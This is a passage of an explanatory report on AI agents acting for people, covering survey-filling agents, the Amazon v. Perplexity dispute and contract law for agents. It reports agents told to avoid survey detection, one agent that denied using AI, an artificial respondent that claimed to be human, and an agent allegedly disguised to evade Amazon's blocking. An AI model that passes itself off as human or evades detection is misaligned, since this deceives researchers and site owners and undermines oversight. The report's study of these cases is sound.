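Some of this help leaves the respondent's opinion intact. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, note that participants may use a chatbot to translate the instructions or improve their writing. They see no clear line between such help and handing the whole study to a chatbot. But in 55% of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found, ChatGPT had supplied content for a subjective or personal answer, such as an attitude or a preference.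 Even if a worker answers 29 of 30 questions alone and takes only one opinion from ChatGPT, it has still replaced the worker's opinion on that question.

### Browser agents and a request for human answers

Xu and Malkin found no sign that their participants had used browser agents, which were not widely available at the time. In February 2026 they tested the browser agents Gemini, Claude and Perplexity. Each agent attempted the ordinary survey, a version that asked participants to answer without AI, and a version that blocked copying and pasting. The researchers used three kinds of prompt. One only asked the agent to fill out the survey, one added that the user was strongly for or against new technology, and one asked the agent to avoid detection. They ran each combination ten times, for a total of 270 runs.

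| Agent | Ordinary survey | Survey asking for human answers only | Survey with pasting blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Claude | 17 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Perplexity | 21 of 30 | 7 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

Gemini completed none of its 90 runs because it inferred from the consent form that the survey needed authentic human responses. Claude completed more than half of the ordinary surveys but none of the surveys with a request for human answers. The request reduced Perplexity's completions from 21 to 7. Perplexity has a zero in the last column because it enters text by pasting, which got it stuck.

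Completion also depended on the prompt. On the ordinary survey, Claude finished five of ten runs after a bare request and nine of ten when the prompt included the user's view of technology. When it declined, it explained that surveys usually ask for personal opinions. One sentence about technology was apparently enough to overcome this objection, although it gave Claude little basis for answering specific questions, such as whether the user would let a drone film the back garden. Both agents were less willing when asked to avoid detection, and Claude completed three runs and Perplexity two.

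The survey also asked which AI tools the respondent had used. Perplexity disclosed AI use in 27 of its 28 completed surveys, though in one of those it named ChatGPT instead of itself. Claude identified itself correctly in 33 of 35, named ChatGPT once and denied using AI once. In total, the agents disclosed AI use in 61 of their 63 completed surveys. All 150 people in the Prolific groups denied using AI, although Xu and Malkin's copy-and-paste test had flagged five of them.

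Not every agent can be expected to be this honest. The researchers tested three products with their default settings on versions of one survey, and companies change their models often. A user could also tell an agent to lie. When Westwood asked the artificial respondent whether it was human, it said yes in every trial because it had been instructed to play a human. Zhang and colleagues told three commercial agents not to admit they were AI and still obtained completed surveys, but they counted only completed runs, so their results do not show how often the agents refused.

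A plain request for human answers may therefore stop someone who delegates a survey without much thought, but it will do little against someone who intends to deceive. Xu and Malkin still recommend including the request, and asking about AI use at the end, because both take almost no effort to add. Platforms could also require proof that a respondent is a person, but Westwood points out that checking identity at the start does not guarantee that the same person answers the questions.

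### Why knowing the principal is not enough

Suppose a city asks residents whether they would support a charge for driving into the centre, and an agent responds for its principal. The agent has read ten years of the principal's messages, answers only once, from the principal's own account, and tries to answer as the principal would. The principal has often complained about taxes and parking, so the agent chooses "oppose". If asked, the principal might have thought about a child's asthma and chosen "support", or might have had no opinion.

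The city wanted the answer the resident would give after considering the question. The agent submitted a prediction of that answer, based on what the resident had said earlier. The prediction may be right, but the city cannot find out how often such predictions are right without asking residents, which is what the survey was for. "Don't know" is also a useful result, because it shows that people have not made up their minds.

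Polls often measure change too, such as whether voters have turned against the mayor after a scandal. An agent working from last year's messages may report last year's opinion, and it will do so most confidently for people who used to hold firm views.

Errors matter more when many agents make the same one. When people misread questions or click the wrong box, their errors go in different directions, and much of the effect cancels out in a large sample. Agents built on the same model may all err in the same direction. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared real Prolific respondents with AI copies of them on questions about quantitative and intuitive skills. The averages were quite similar, but the copies' answers consistently varied less. Losing that variation can be serious even when the average is right. If five neighbours rate a bus route 1 out of 9 and five rate it 9, the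 average is 5. Ten agents that all answer 5 produce the same average, but their answers hide the fact that the bus doesn't serve half the street.

The argument is weaker for questions of fact. In a survey of household spending, an agent with access to the bank account could report last month's electricity bill more accurately than its principal could from memory. Lin (2026), in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, argues that researchers have to specify whose thinking a study is meant to measure before they can decide whether AI involvement contaminates it. A study of how people work with their chatbots would need to include the chatbots. A respondent who dictates every answer to an agent is using it only to write the answers down, as an exam candidate uses a scribe.

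The proxies that AAPOR allows differ from undisclosed AI agents, although a parent's answer for a child is also partly a guess. The parent, like a medical surrogate, stands in for someone who cannot take part, and the researcher knows who is answering. When an agent answers without disclosure, the researcher gets a guess that looks like the person's opinion. Agents that learn a voter's preferences raise a related problem in elections, which are meant to make a decision rather than measure opinion.

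### Openly simulated respondents

Some companies sell silicon sampling, in which a researcher asks an AI model how various kinds of people would answer a survey and reports the results without interviewing anyone. If the report discloses this, the model is not posing as a respondent, and readers can decide how much to trust it. An undisclosed agent in a survey of people is worse in this respect, because the researcher does not know which answers to discount.

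AAPOR also requires researchers to label simulated cases. A task force it commissioned warns of particularly serious risks in using synthetic responses for anything beyond clearly labelled pretesting, pilot work or exploratory checks (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026, *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*). According to *Psychometric applications of generative artificial intelligence*, simulated respondents may help researchers find faulty questions before testing them on people, but cannot replace human samples for estimating how common or severe a symptom is.

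50+1, a site that combines polls to estimate public opinion, excludes polls with AI-generated respondents because, in its view, a poll measures opinion by asking people. The Pew Research Center does not simulate opinion either, according to *Pew Research warns AI-generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026).

The label on a simulated result can also get lost between the company that produced it and the people who read about it. The Straits Times' *It's called 'silicon sampling' and it's going to ruin public opinion polling* (2026) describes an Axios story on maternal health, which reported that a majority of people trusted their doctors and nurses. The finding came from a computer simulation by the start-up Aaru. Axios did not mention this at first but later added an editor's note.

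## Shopping accounts: Amazon v. Perplexity

A pollster needs the respondent's own opinion, but an online shop mostly needs to be paid. If an agent orders batteries for a customer, the customer gets the batteries and the shop gets paid. Amazon still forbids customers to shop through agents it has not authorised. In November 2025 it sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser contains an agent that was shopping in customers' Amazon accounts at their request. The case raised the new legal question of whether the maker of such an agent breaks the law against hacking when the customer agrees to the agent's use of the account but the shop does not.

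### How Comet shopped

A customer who had signed in to Amazon could ask Comet's agent, which the courts call the Assistant, to find a product, compare it with others and place the order. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), from a blog that follows AI lawsuits, quotes the appeals court on how this worked. The Assistant took screenshots of the page in the customer's browser and sent them to Perplexity's servers. The servers sent back instructions for navigating the site, and the customer's browser carried them out. Amazon's servers therefore received requests only from the customer's computer.

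Amazon traces the dispute to an earlier Perplexity tool called "Buy with Pro". According to Retail Insight Network, Amazon alleges that in November 2024 the tool placed orders through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed itself, some of which had Prime, Amazon's paid delivery scheme. With Comet, customers used their own accounts. Amazon says it noticed Comet in August 2025 and objected, and that Perplexity responded by releasing new versions designed to avoid detection.

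A browser sends each website a user-agent string, a line of text that identifies the software making the request. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a law firm's account of the case, reports that Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. This nondisclosure was central to Amazon's complaint. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person.

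Amazon called Comet's visits a trespass that "involves code rather than a lockpick", according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025). CX Dive reports that Perplexity replied that Amazon "does not believe in your right to hire labor".

### The anti-hacking law and the first ruling

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 is the main US federal law against hacking. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges under it, and victims can sue. According to *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, by the law firm Cooley, a company that sues must prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer, without authorisation or beyond what was authorised, and obtained information from it. The company must also prove a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Almost any computer connected to the internet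 counts as protected. Amazon also sued under California's equivalent law.

Amazon asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that a court can make before trial if the claimant is likely to win. Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted it on 9 March 2026. The customers had permission to use their accounts and had let the Assistant in, but Amazon had told Perplexity to stay out. Chesney decided that the customers' consent did not override Amazon's refusal, though she thought the question was close, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

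Chesney relied on a 2016 decision about Power Ventures, a company that had sent messages through Facebook with its users' consent. Facebook told the company to stop, but it continued, and the appeals court held it liable. On this view, a customer's consent is not enough to let an agent use a site that has banned it, just as a tenant's invitation does not let a guest cross the lobby when the landlord has banned them from the building.

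The injunction would have kept Perplexity's agents out of the password-protected parts of Amazon's site and made Perplexity destroy the data they had collected there (eWeek, *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*). It never took effect. Chesney delayed the order for seven days so that Perplexity could appeal, and the appeals court then suspended it until the appeal was over (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 17 March 2026).

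### Who "accesses" the shop

The appeal went to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Perplexity argued that a ruling for Amazon would let platforms use a criminal statute to block competing technology that their users had chosen to install, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* (2026). The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute filed a joint brief for Perplexity (ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026)), as did a group that included the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Firefox maker Mozilla. News/Media Alliance (2026), a publishers' group, supported Amazon.

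At the hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", with Perplexity itself then entering Amazon's computers. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," he added, according to a news report carried by Stockopedia. Judge John Hinderaker, also on the panel, pointed out that the 1986 law was not written with AI in mind and asked whether an AI agent ever has intent.

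On 4 August 2026 the panel cancelled the injunction. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation, and the judges read "whoever" as a person. They called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). This alone did not help Perplexity, because a company counts as a person under the statute. The judges still had to decide whether Perplexity or the customer was using the tool.

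The judges treated the customer, not Perplexity, as the one who accessed Amazon, because the customer gave the order, the customer's browser sent the requests, and Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. They had in mind something like a shopper who walks around a store while a friend on the phone suggests which aisle to try, where only the shopper has entered the store. The comparison fits less well when the customer gives one instruction and then does something else, because the agent then makes most of the decisions.

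The judges said Power Ventures was different because its own systems had caused messages to appear on Facebook. They considered a case about BrandTotal more similar. BrandTotal's browser extension only collected data that Facebook had already sent to the user's computer. The Assistant was more active than that extension, but neither company's servers had contacted the website directly.

The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. If using the Assistant without Amazon's permission was hacking, customers who asked it to buy toothpaste might be committing a crime. That risk is a strong reason for caution with the CFAA in particular, because it defines the crime and the civil claim in the same words.

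Chesney had considered whose permission counted, but the Ninth Circuit held that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers, in which case it needed nobody's permission. The ruling therefore leaves open whether a customer's consent can override a shop's refusal. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) also notes that the ruling focuses on access.

The panel was also unimpressed by the harm Amazon described. Amazon argued in part that the Assistant might miss the best product or price. The judges considered this harm weak and abstract, and it would mostly be the customer's loss anyway. They were also unconvinced by Amazon's security concerns. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

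### A ruling that depends on the wiring

The panel wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." Its conclusion depends on facts about Comet that a customer would hardly notice. Cooley expects that a company might be the one accessing a site if its own servers contacted the site directly or if it kept more control over the agent.

Some agents already work that way. ChatGPT can shop through the customer's own Chrome browser, much as Comet shopped through its own browser, or through a remote cloud browser. A customer could type the same request for a kettle in both cases, and the agent's maker might be exposed to liability under the CFAA in only one of them.

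The distinction follows from the court's definition of access as entering a computer system, which makes it matter which machine enters. But it is a rather arbitrary way to decide who may shop for whom. It could also push developers, for legal reasons, to route their agents through customers' computers, where they are harder for a shop to recognise.

The decision was also only a prediction of who would win, based on the evidence so far. The case went back to the district court, where more evidence could change the result.

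### What Amazon can still do

Amazon asked for a rehearing on 18 August. According to FindLaw, it wanted the full Ninth Circuit to take the case instead of a three-judge panel. In its filing, quoted by MLex (2026), Amazon warned of "powerful, fast-evolving, and potentially destructive AI agents" entering secure systems on terms the owners could not set. The court denied the request on 10 September.

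Amazon can still rely on contract law, because the judges said in a footnote that their ruling did not stop it from regulating access through its terms of service. But *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, points out that Amazon's terms on agents are addressed to users who "use, allow, enable, or cause the deployment of an Agent". On that reading, the customers, not Perplexity, broke the terms.

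If customers are the ones who access Amazon, as the Ninth Circuit reasoned, they are also the obvious people to hold responsible. Eric Goldman, a law professor commenting on the same page as McCarthy, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against them. Amazon has little reason to sue people who are trying to buy things from it, but suspending an account costs a shop much less than going to court. Goldman also worries that if such terms are enforced, people would have to check every site's rules before an ordinary visit.

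Amazon can also pursue other claims against Perplexity, and Ropes & Gray lists unfair competition and trespass to chattels. Trespass to chattels is an old claim for interfering with someone's movable property, and US courts have extended it to computer servers. US law also allows a claim against an outsider who induces someone to break a contract.

An earlier case shows how much these other claims can matter. The data company hiQ copied public profiles from LinkedIn, and in 2022 the Ninth Circuit ruled in its favour under the CFAA. The district court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ. Perplexity's victory in August could also prove temporary.

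Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that the complaint relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the Ninth Circuit. The accusation could matter because the ruling rests on the court's understanding of how Comet communicates. For instance, proof that Perplexity's servers had contacted Amazon's directly would remove the fact that distinguished this case from Power Ventures.

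Amazon can also refuse to serve an agent. The Ninth Circuit cancelled an order that would have kept Perplexity out, but did not require Amazon to admit any agent. On 20 September Amazon began to block Muse, a new assistant from Meta, after Meta declined a request to remove Amazon from it. Customers who used Muse to shop there saw a notice that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" violated the terms they had agreed to. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents as well.

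Amazon can block only the agents it recognises, and it had already tried to block Comet before going to court. If a developer disguises its agent after a block, lawyers will have to argue about what the disguise means legally. Ropes & Gray think the CFAA protects a site best when the data sits behind a clear technical barrier such as a login, but Comet's customers had logged in with their own passwords.

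### The customer's tool and the owner's shop

Perplexity's strongest argument starts from the customer's account. The customer is already allowed to shop at Amazon, pays for the order and could do each step by hand. Nobody thinks a customer needs Amazon's consent to use a password manager, or a screen reader that speaks the page aloud to a blind person. An agent does more than these tools, but it may meet the same need for someone who has trouble using a mouse.

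The comparison with a hired assistant helps Perplexity less than it seems to, because a shopkeeper can see a human assistant, ask whom they are buying for, and send them away if they keep causing damage. Perplexity wanted its Assistant to have the same freedom as a hired assistant, but also to look exactly like the customer to Amazon.

Perplexity had a reason not to label its agents, since Amazon had already said it would not authorise them. If shops use identification only to turn agents away, an honest agent does worse than a disguised one. This doesn't excuse the disguise, but it suggests that demands for openness will fail unless shops admit at least some agents that identify themselves.

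Amazon's strongest argument is about data. An account can show a home address and years of purchases, some of them private. Ballard Spahr (2026), another law firm, summarises Amazon's allegation that Comet sent private account information to Perplexity's servers. Perplexity said in its public reply, quoted by Digital Commerce 360 (2025), that it stored login details only on the customer's device. That covers passwords but not other private information, such as the name, address and pregnancy test that a screenshot of an order page can reveal.

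Meta's answer on Muse has the same gap. Amazon says that Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details and does not identify itself while browsing. At launch, Meta had said that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods" and that whatever users share goes into secure storage. Even if this is accurate, it doesn't cover everything an agent reads on the page. But customers' purchases are their own business, and a customer who understands the risk may reasonably decide to share them.

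Amazon also wants control over how people shop. It complained that Comet offered a "significantly degraded" shopping experience, and that agents skip the personalised parts of its pages and so show people products without taking their history into account. Perplexity says Amazon would rather show customers advertisements and sponsored results. These accounts partly overlap, because the pages that recommend products also carry the paid placements.

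Amazon also has agents of its own to protect. PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute* mentions Amazon's shopping chatbot, Rufus, and a feature called "Buy For Me", which buys from other companies' websites without the customer leaving Amazon's app. In August 2025 Amazon used robots.txt, a file that lists the pages a site wants automated visitors to leave alone, to tell several AI companies' bots to keep out. Two months later its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that Amazon was talking to possible partners about outside agents.

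An Amazon spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which Amazon thinks should respect a restaurant's decision whether to take part. The comparison is fair in that a business that handles the complaints has an interest in who takes the orders. If an agent picks the wrong size of shoe, Amazon may have to process the return, whether or not the purchase binds the customer. But a delivery app advertises the restaurant to new customers and usually takes a share of the price, while a Comet user already had an account with Amazon.

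If data handling were Amazon's only concern, it could publish security conditions and admit every agent that met them. Admitting only the agents of chosen partners also protects its advertising and its own assistants. The security concern may still be real, and a court will have to decide how much of the ban it justifies.

### One purchase and a thousand

Congress had dealt with shopping software once before, but more narrowly. The Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016 applies to tickets for concerts, plays, sports and similar events at venues that hold more than 200 people. It forbids bypassing the technical controls that sellers use to enforce their posted purchase limits or the order in which buyers are served. It also forbids reselling tickets obtained this way if the reseller took part in the bypassing or should have known about it. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer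 protection agency, enforces the act together with the states.

Suppose a hall has 10,000 seats and the organiser allows four tickets per person. A fan whose agent buys four tickets through the fan's own account gets no more than the organiser allows. If a ticket broker has 1,000 accounts and an agent buys four tickets on each, the broker gets 4,000 seats, or 40% of the hall, although each order looks the same as the fan's.

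The harm comes from how many tickets one buyer holds. A broker who paid students to type in the same thousand orders would do as much damage without an agent. The BOTS Act fits this fairly well, because it protects the ticket limit and does not ban buying with software. A general ban on agents, if it worked, would stop both the broker's agent and the fan's.

If a thousand fans each send an agent to buy four tickets, they take the same 4,000 seats, but the seats are distributed as the organiser intended. This may still be unfair if agents reach the checkout in seconds and fans without agents never get a chance. A lottery for places in the queue would solve that, and the organiser wouldn't need to find out who used software.

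Large numbers of honest agents can also burden a shop by adding traffic and reducing advertising income, and purchase limits address neither problem. One customer who never sees a sponsored listing makes no difference to Amazon's income, but if most customers stopped seeing these listings, sellers would stop paying for them. To control the traffic, a shop could reasonably limit how fast agents send requests. A rule to protect advertising is harder to justify, because customers have never been obliged to look at ads.

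Goldman sees a link between the ticket cases and Comet. In 2007 Ticketmaster won against RMG, a company whose software helped brokers to grab scarce tickets. Goldman asks whether Ticketmaster should have been able to pursue only the brokers, if the customer is always the one who acts. One possible difference is that RMG, as Goldman understands the murky facts, passed the brokers' requests through many of its own internet addresses so that Ticketmaster would block fewer of them. Perplexity also kept helping after it had supplied its software, by giving instructions for each page, but the requests still came from the customer's computer.

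A newer bill, the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051), deals with agents directly. It was introduced in the Senate on 21 July 2026, two weeks before the Ninth Circuit ruled. One section covers delegability, meaning whether users can hand their tasks on a platform to an agent. The bill also provides for registration with the Federal Trade Commission and for duties that agents owe to their users.

These separate remedies would bind no one unless Congress passes the bill, and they would change Amazon's position by very different amounts. A legal right to delegate could override a platform's ban and so answer the question the Ninth Circuit avoided. Registration alone would let Amazon identify who was responsible for an agent but leave it free to refuse the agent's business. Duties to users could govern what happens to the screenshots, which matters to customers whether or not Amazon wants the agent on its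 site.

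## Contracts made by AI agents

When a shop accepts an AI agent's order for a kettle, the customer owes the shop for the kettle. If the agent clicks "I agree" at the checkout, the customer is usually bound by the terms too, even if they never saw the page. Lawmakers wrote rules for this in the 1990s, when companies' computers already ordered stock from one another. The rules work fairly well for consumers' agents, except when an agent buys the wrong thing.

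### The rules on electronic agents

The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model statute that every US state except New York has adopted, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. It defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to a message "without review or action by an individual". Under section 14, two such programs can make a contract even if no human knew what they were doing, and a program can make one with a person. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14* follows the model text almost word for word.

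According to the drafters' official comments, the intention a contract requires comes from the people who program and use the machine, so the program doesn't need any of its own. Section 9 attributes a record or signature to a person if it was that person's act, and the comments count what a person's electronic agent does as the person's own act. One of their examples is a computer that sends a purchase order in its owner's name when stock runs low.

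By the same reasoning, if an agent types a patient's name on a dentist's form, the patient has probably signed it, at least for billing purposes. The signature may not count as consent to treatment, because the act leaves the effect of a signature to the circumstances and to other law. The act also preserves consumer laws that require separate initials beside an important clause. Those laws are meant to make consumers notice the clause, and having an agent type the initials defeats that purpose.

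The drafters had in mind programs that follow preset rules. They foresaw that later programs might "act autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts free to interpret the definition accordingly.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) addressed such systems in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in July 2024. The model law binds nobody until a country enacts it. It covers systems that may respond differently to the same input, and was published with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2025). Under article 5, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because no human reviewed it. Article 7 lets the parties agree on how to attribute a system's actions. If they have not agreed, the actions are attributed to the person who uses the system to carry them out, and an unexpected outcome alone does not change this. To identify that person,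 the guide suggests considering who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. For a shopping agent, these factors mostly point to the customer, although the developer controls much of how the agent works.

Neither text obliges a shop to deal with agents, so Amazon can still turn them away. Consumer law may also add protections that the general rules lack. In 2025 the European Law Institute, which drafts model rules for legislators, adopted a set on digital assistants for consumer contracts. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) proposes terms for businesses, but the institute had not approved the May 2026 draft.

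### Why an AI agent is not a legal agent

A human travel agent has to put the client's interests first, tell the client about important facts, take reasonable care and follow lawful instructions. A client who loses money because the travel agent broke one of these duties can sue. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, argues that software cannot reliably meet any of these duties. Software also has no money, reputation or freedom to lose, so the threat of a lawsuit does not make it more careful.

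If an employee buys something the employer has forbidden, the employer can sometimes refuse to pay because the employee had no authority to buy it. The seller can still insist on payment if the employer had given the seller reason to believe that the employee was allowed to buy, which lawyers call apparent authority. If the employer doesn't have to pay, the seller may have a claim against the employee. But when the law treats an AI agent as a tool, as the US act does, there is no second person who could lack authority. The customer's spending limit is then like a private setting on the customer's own machine, and a seller who never saw it can treat the order as the customer's. A customer may therefore have less protection when software goes against instructions than when an employee does.

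Loyalty is also harder to enforce. Cheong and colleagues cite a test of 23 language models in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. A human broker who took a secret commission might have to hand it over to the client. Software has no commission to hand over, so the customer has to pursue the company behind it and show that the company owed them a duty.

*Agents Aren't Agents* suggests that a company which offers to act for its users could itself be their legal agent. Its example is an imaginary literary agency whose software pitches manuscripts to publishers. The agency would be the writer's legal agent and would answer for everything its software did. In practice, providers' terms often limit their duties and cap what users can claim. A traveller who books through an airline's own AI agent is in a different position, because that agent acts for the airline.

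### A chatbot's wrong advice

Air Canada once tried to avoid liability by treating a chatbot on its website as a separate party. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt was booking a flight after a grandmother's death. The chatbot suggested that passengers could apply for the lower bereavement fare after buying a ticket. Airline staff later told Moffatt that this was wrong. Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability* reports that Moffatt asked for 880 Canadian dollars, the difference between the two fares.

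Air Canada argued that the correct information was elsewhere on its website, according to Business Law Today. The airline also suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, called this "a remarkable submission", as the law firm Lerners reports. In February 2024 the tribunal decided that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, according to Thompson (2024) in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*.

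The tribunal based the award on negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement that someone relies on and loses money as a result. It did not have to decide whether a chatbot can make a contract or what happens when a customer's own agent makes an error, and its decisions don't bind other courts. But its reason for rejecting Air Canada's defence also applies to a customer who blames an agent, since neither the chatbot nor the agent is a person who could be held responsible.

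### A trade at 250 times the market price

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide whether a contract between two programs was binding when the price was absurd. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and its own program placed most of the standing offers there. On 13 April 2017, the company changed some passwords but forgot to update the program to match. The program could no longer read prices from other exchanges, so it stopped placing new offers.

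Six days later, few offers were left. The exchange's software flagged two traders who might be unable to repay the ether, a cryptocurrency, that they had borrowed, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. B2C2, a trading firm, had set its software to use a price of 10 bitcoin per ether when it had too little market data, while the going rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoin, when the market value was about 12 bitcoin.

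Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the buyers had been mistaken about the price. In Singapore, as in many other places, a mistake by one side can undo a contract if the other side knew about it, but no human at B2C2 knew about these trades when they happened.

The majority of the judges instead asked whether B2C2's programmer, Maxime Boonen, knew or should have known that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept the offer, and whether Boonen meant to exploit this. They also considered anything learned before the trade, because someone who discovers a mistake and leaves the program running may be exploiting it too. The trial judge had found that Boonen chose the fallback price mainly to keep the software running and saw no real possibility of a sale at that price. The court upheld the contracts and found that Quoine had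 broken its agreement with B2C2 by cancelling the trades.

The judges could look to the programmer's state of mind because B2C2's software was deterministic: it always gave the same output for the same input. An agent built on a language model may choose different flights on two identical requests, and no programmer has chosen either. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* discusses how the rules on mistake should apply to such systems. UNCITRAL considered adding guidance on a user's state of mind but left the matter to judges. With a consumer agent, a judge would at least have the user's request, which is often better evidence of what the user wanted than the code.

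### One refundable ticket

Suppose a traveller tells an agent to buy one refundable ticket to Denver for less than $400. The agent buys two non-refundable tickets at $350 each.

If a human assistant had done this, the traveller could argue that the assistant had no authority to buy a second ticket or a non-refundable one. The airline would have to establish apparent authority, perhaps by showing that the traveller had let the assistant book through the same account for years. The traveller's argument is much weaker with an AI agent, because the US act treats the order as the traveller's own, and article 7 of the UN text leads to the same result. The traveller owes $700 unless some other rule helps.

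Under section 10 of the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act*, a person who types 2 instead of 1 on an automated website can cancel the transaction if the site gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. The person also has to report the error promptly, return anything received and not have benefited from it. Section 10 covers only human errors, and the traveller's agent made this one, so the general law of mistake applies. The agent also clicked through the summary page that many airlines show before payment, which would defeat a human's claim under section 10.

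Under the general law, a buyer's mistake seldom undoes a sale if the seller had no reason to notice it, and two non-refundable tickets look like an ordinary booking for a couple. Article 8 of UNCITRAL's model law, which countries may omit when they enact the law, similarly lets the traveller disown the purchase only if the traveller could not reasonably have expected it and the airline knew, or should have known, that the traveller did not expect it. The written request is good evidence of what the traveller expected, but it is harder to prove what the airline knew. A developer's warning that its agent makes mistakes would weaken the traveller's evidence.

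The traveller would have a better case if both tickets were in the same passenger's name on the same flight, or if the agent had told the airline's chatbot that it needed one refundable ticket. The case would be stronger still if the airline had designed its page to select two passengers whenever it detected an agent. The Singapore judges found no such deliberate trap in B2C2's software.

Otherwise the traveller bears the loss, at least at first. A traveller who takes the trip loses $350 on the spare ticket. One who has to cancel loses $700, but would have lost nothing with a refundable ticket. If the airline allows free cancellation for a day, a traveller who checks the confirmation email promptly can avoid both losses.

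The traveller can also try to recover the money from the agent's developer. UNCITRAL's model law does not rule out such claims, but the traveller needs a legal basis for the claim and a reliable record to prove what the instruction was. The developer's terms may be an obstacle. Google's terms, for example, hold users responsible for unexpected purchases.

That is hard to justify when the instruction was as clear as this one. The developer can test the agent and spread the cost of its errors over all its customers, while the traveller can do little but watch it work. Cheong and colleagues think liability should rest with whoever is best placed to manage the risk. This would not always be the developer. If the traveller had only asked the agent to "sort out Denver", a clearer request would have been the easiest way to prevent the error. The airline has the strongest case against being held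 liable, because it never saw the instruction.

### Acts that a person has to do

When an AI agent books a flight, contract law can treat its click as the traveller's without much harm, because the airline mainly needs a passenger who pays. Other legal acts depend on what a particular person decides, knows or promises.

Most couples who marry have to declare their consent in front of an official. The requirement protects each partner's free choice of the other and gives both a last chance to refuse. A few places, including Montana, allow someone else to speak for an absent partner, often a soldier, who has already chosen whom to marry. An AI agent could in principle state that consent for the absent partner, and it could certainly fill in the application for a marriage licence. But if someone told it to find them a suitable spouse and consent to the marriage on their behalf, the agent would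 be making the choice that the requirement is meant to protect.

The US act does not cover the laws on making wills. A will takes effect when the person who made it can no longer explain it, so the law usually requires a signature and witnesses. These are evidence that the person meant what the will provides, was of sound mind and was not under pressure. A lawyer can draft the will, and in many places someone else can sign it if the person is present and asks them to. A will can also let a trustee choose among the grandchildren, provided the person making it decided to leave the choice to the trustee. But if an agent picks the heirs based on ten years of email and signs while its principal is asleep, the result is only a prediction of the principal's wishes, like an agent's answer to an opinion poll.

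An oath makes a particular person answerable for the truth of a statement. The drafters of the US act give the example of a buyer who swears that goods arrived with defects. A court clerk in the same room administers the oath, watches the buyer sign electronically and then does the same. Many states now let notaries do similar work by video, but the buyer still has to appear. An agent could type up the statement. If it also ticked the box marked "I swear" for a buyer who had not read the statement, a court might attribute the tick to the buyer, as it would in a contract. But perjury generally requires a person to know that the statement is false. This buyer would not know what the statement said, so the oath would give them no reason to check it.

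Testimony depends on what a witness saw or heard, and the other side's lawyer tests the witness's memory and honesty by asking questions. An interpreter can translate the answers, much as a scribe writes down an exam candidate's words. An agent that answers from the witness's messages and photographs is no substitute for the witness, because the lawyer would be testing the agent's inferences instead of the witness's memory. The agent's own records can still be useful evidence. In a dispute over the Denver tickets, a log of what the agent read and clicked may be more reliable than the traveller's memory. Under section 13 of the US act, a court cannot exclude the log merely because it is electronic, but whoever relies on it must still show that it is genuine.

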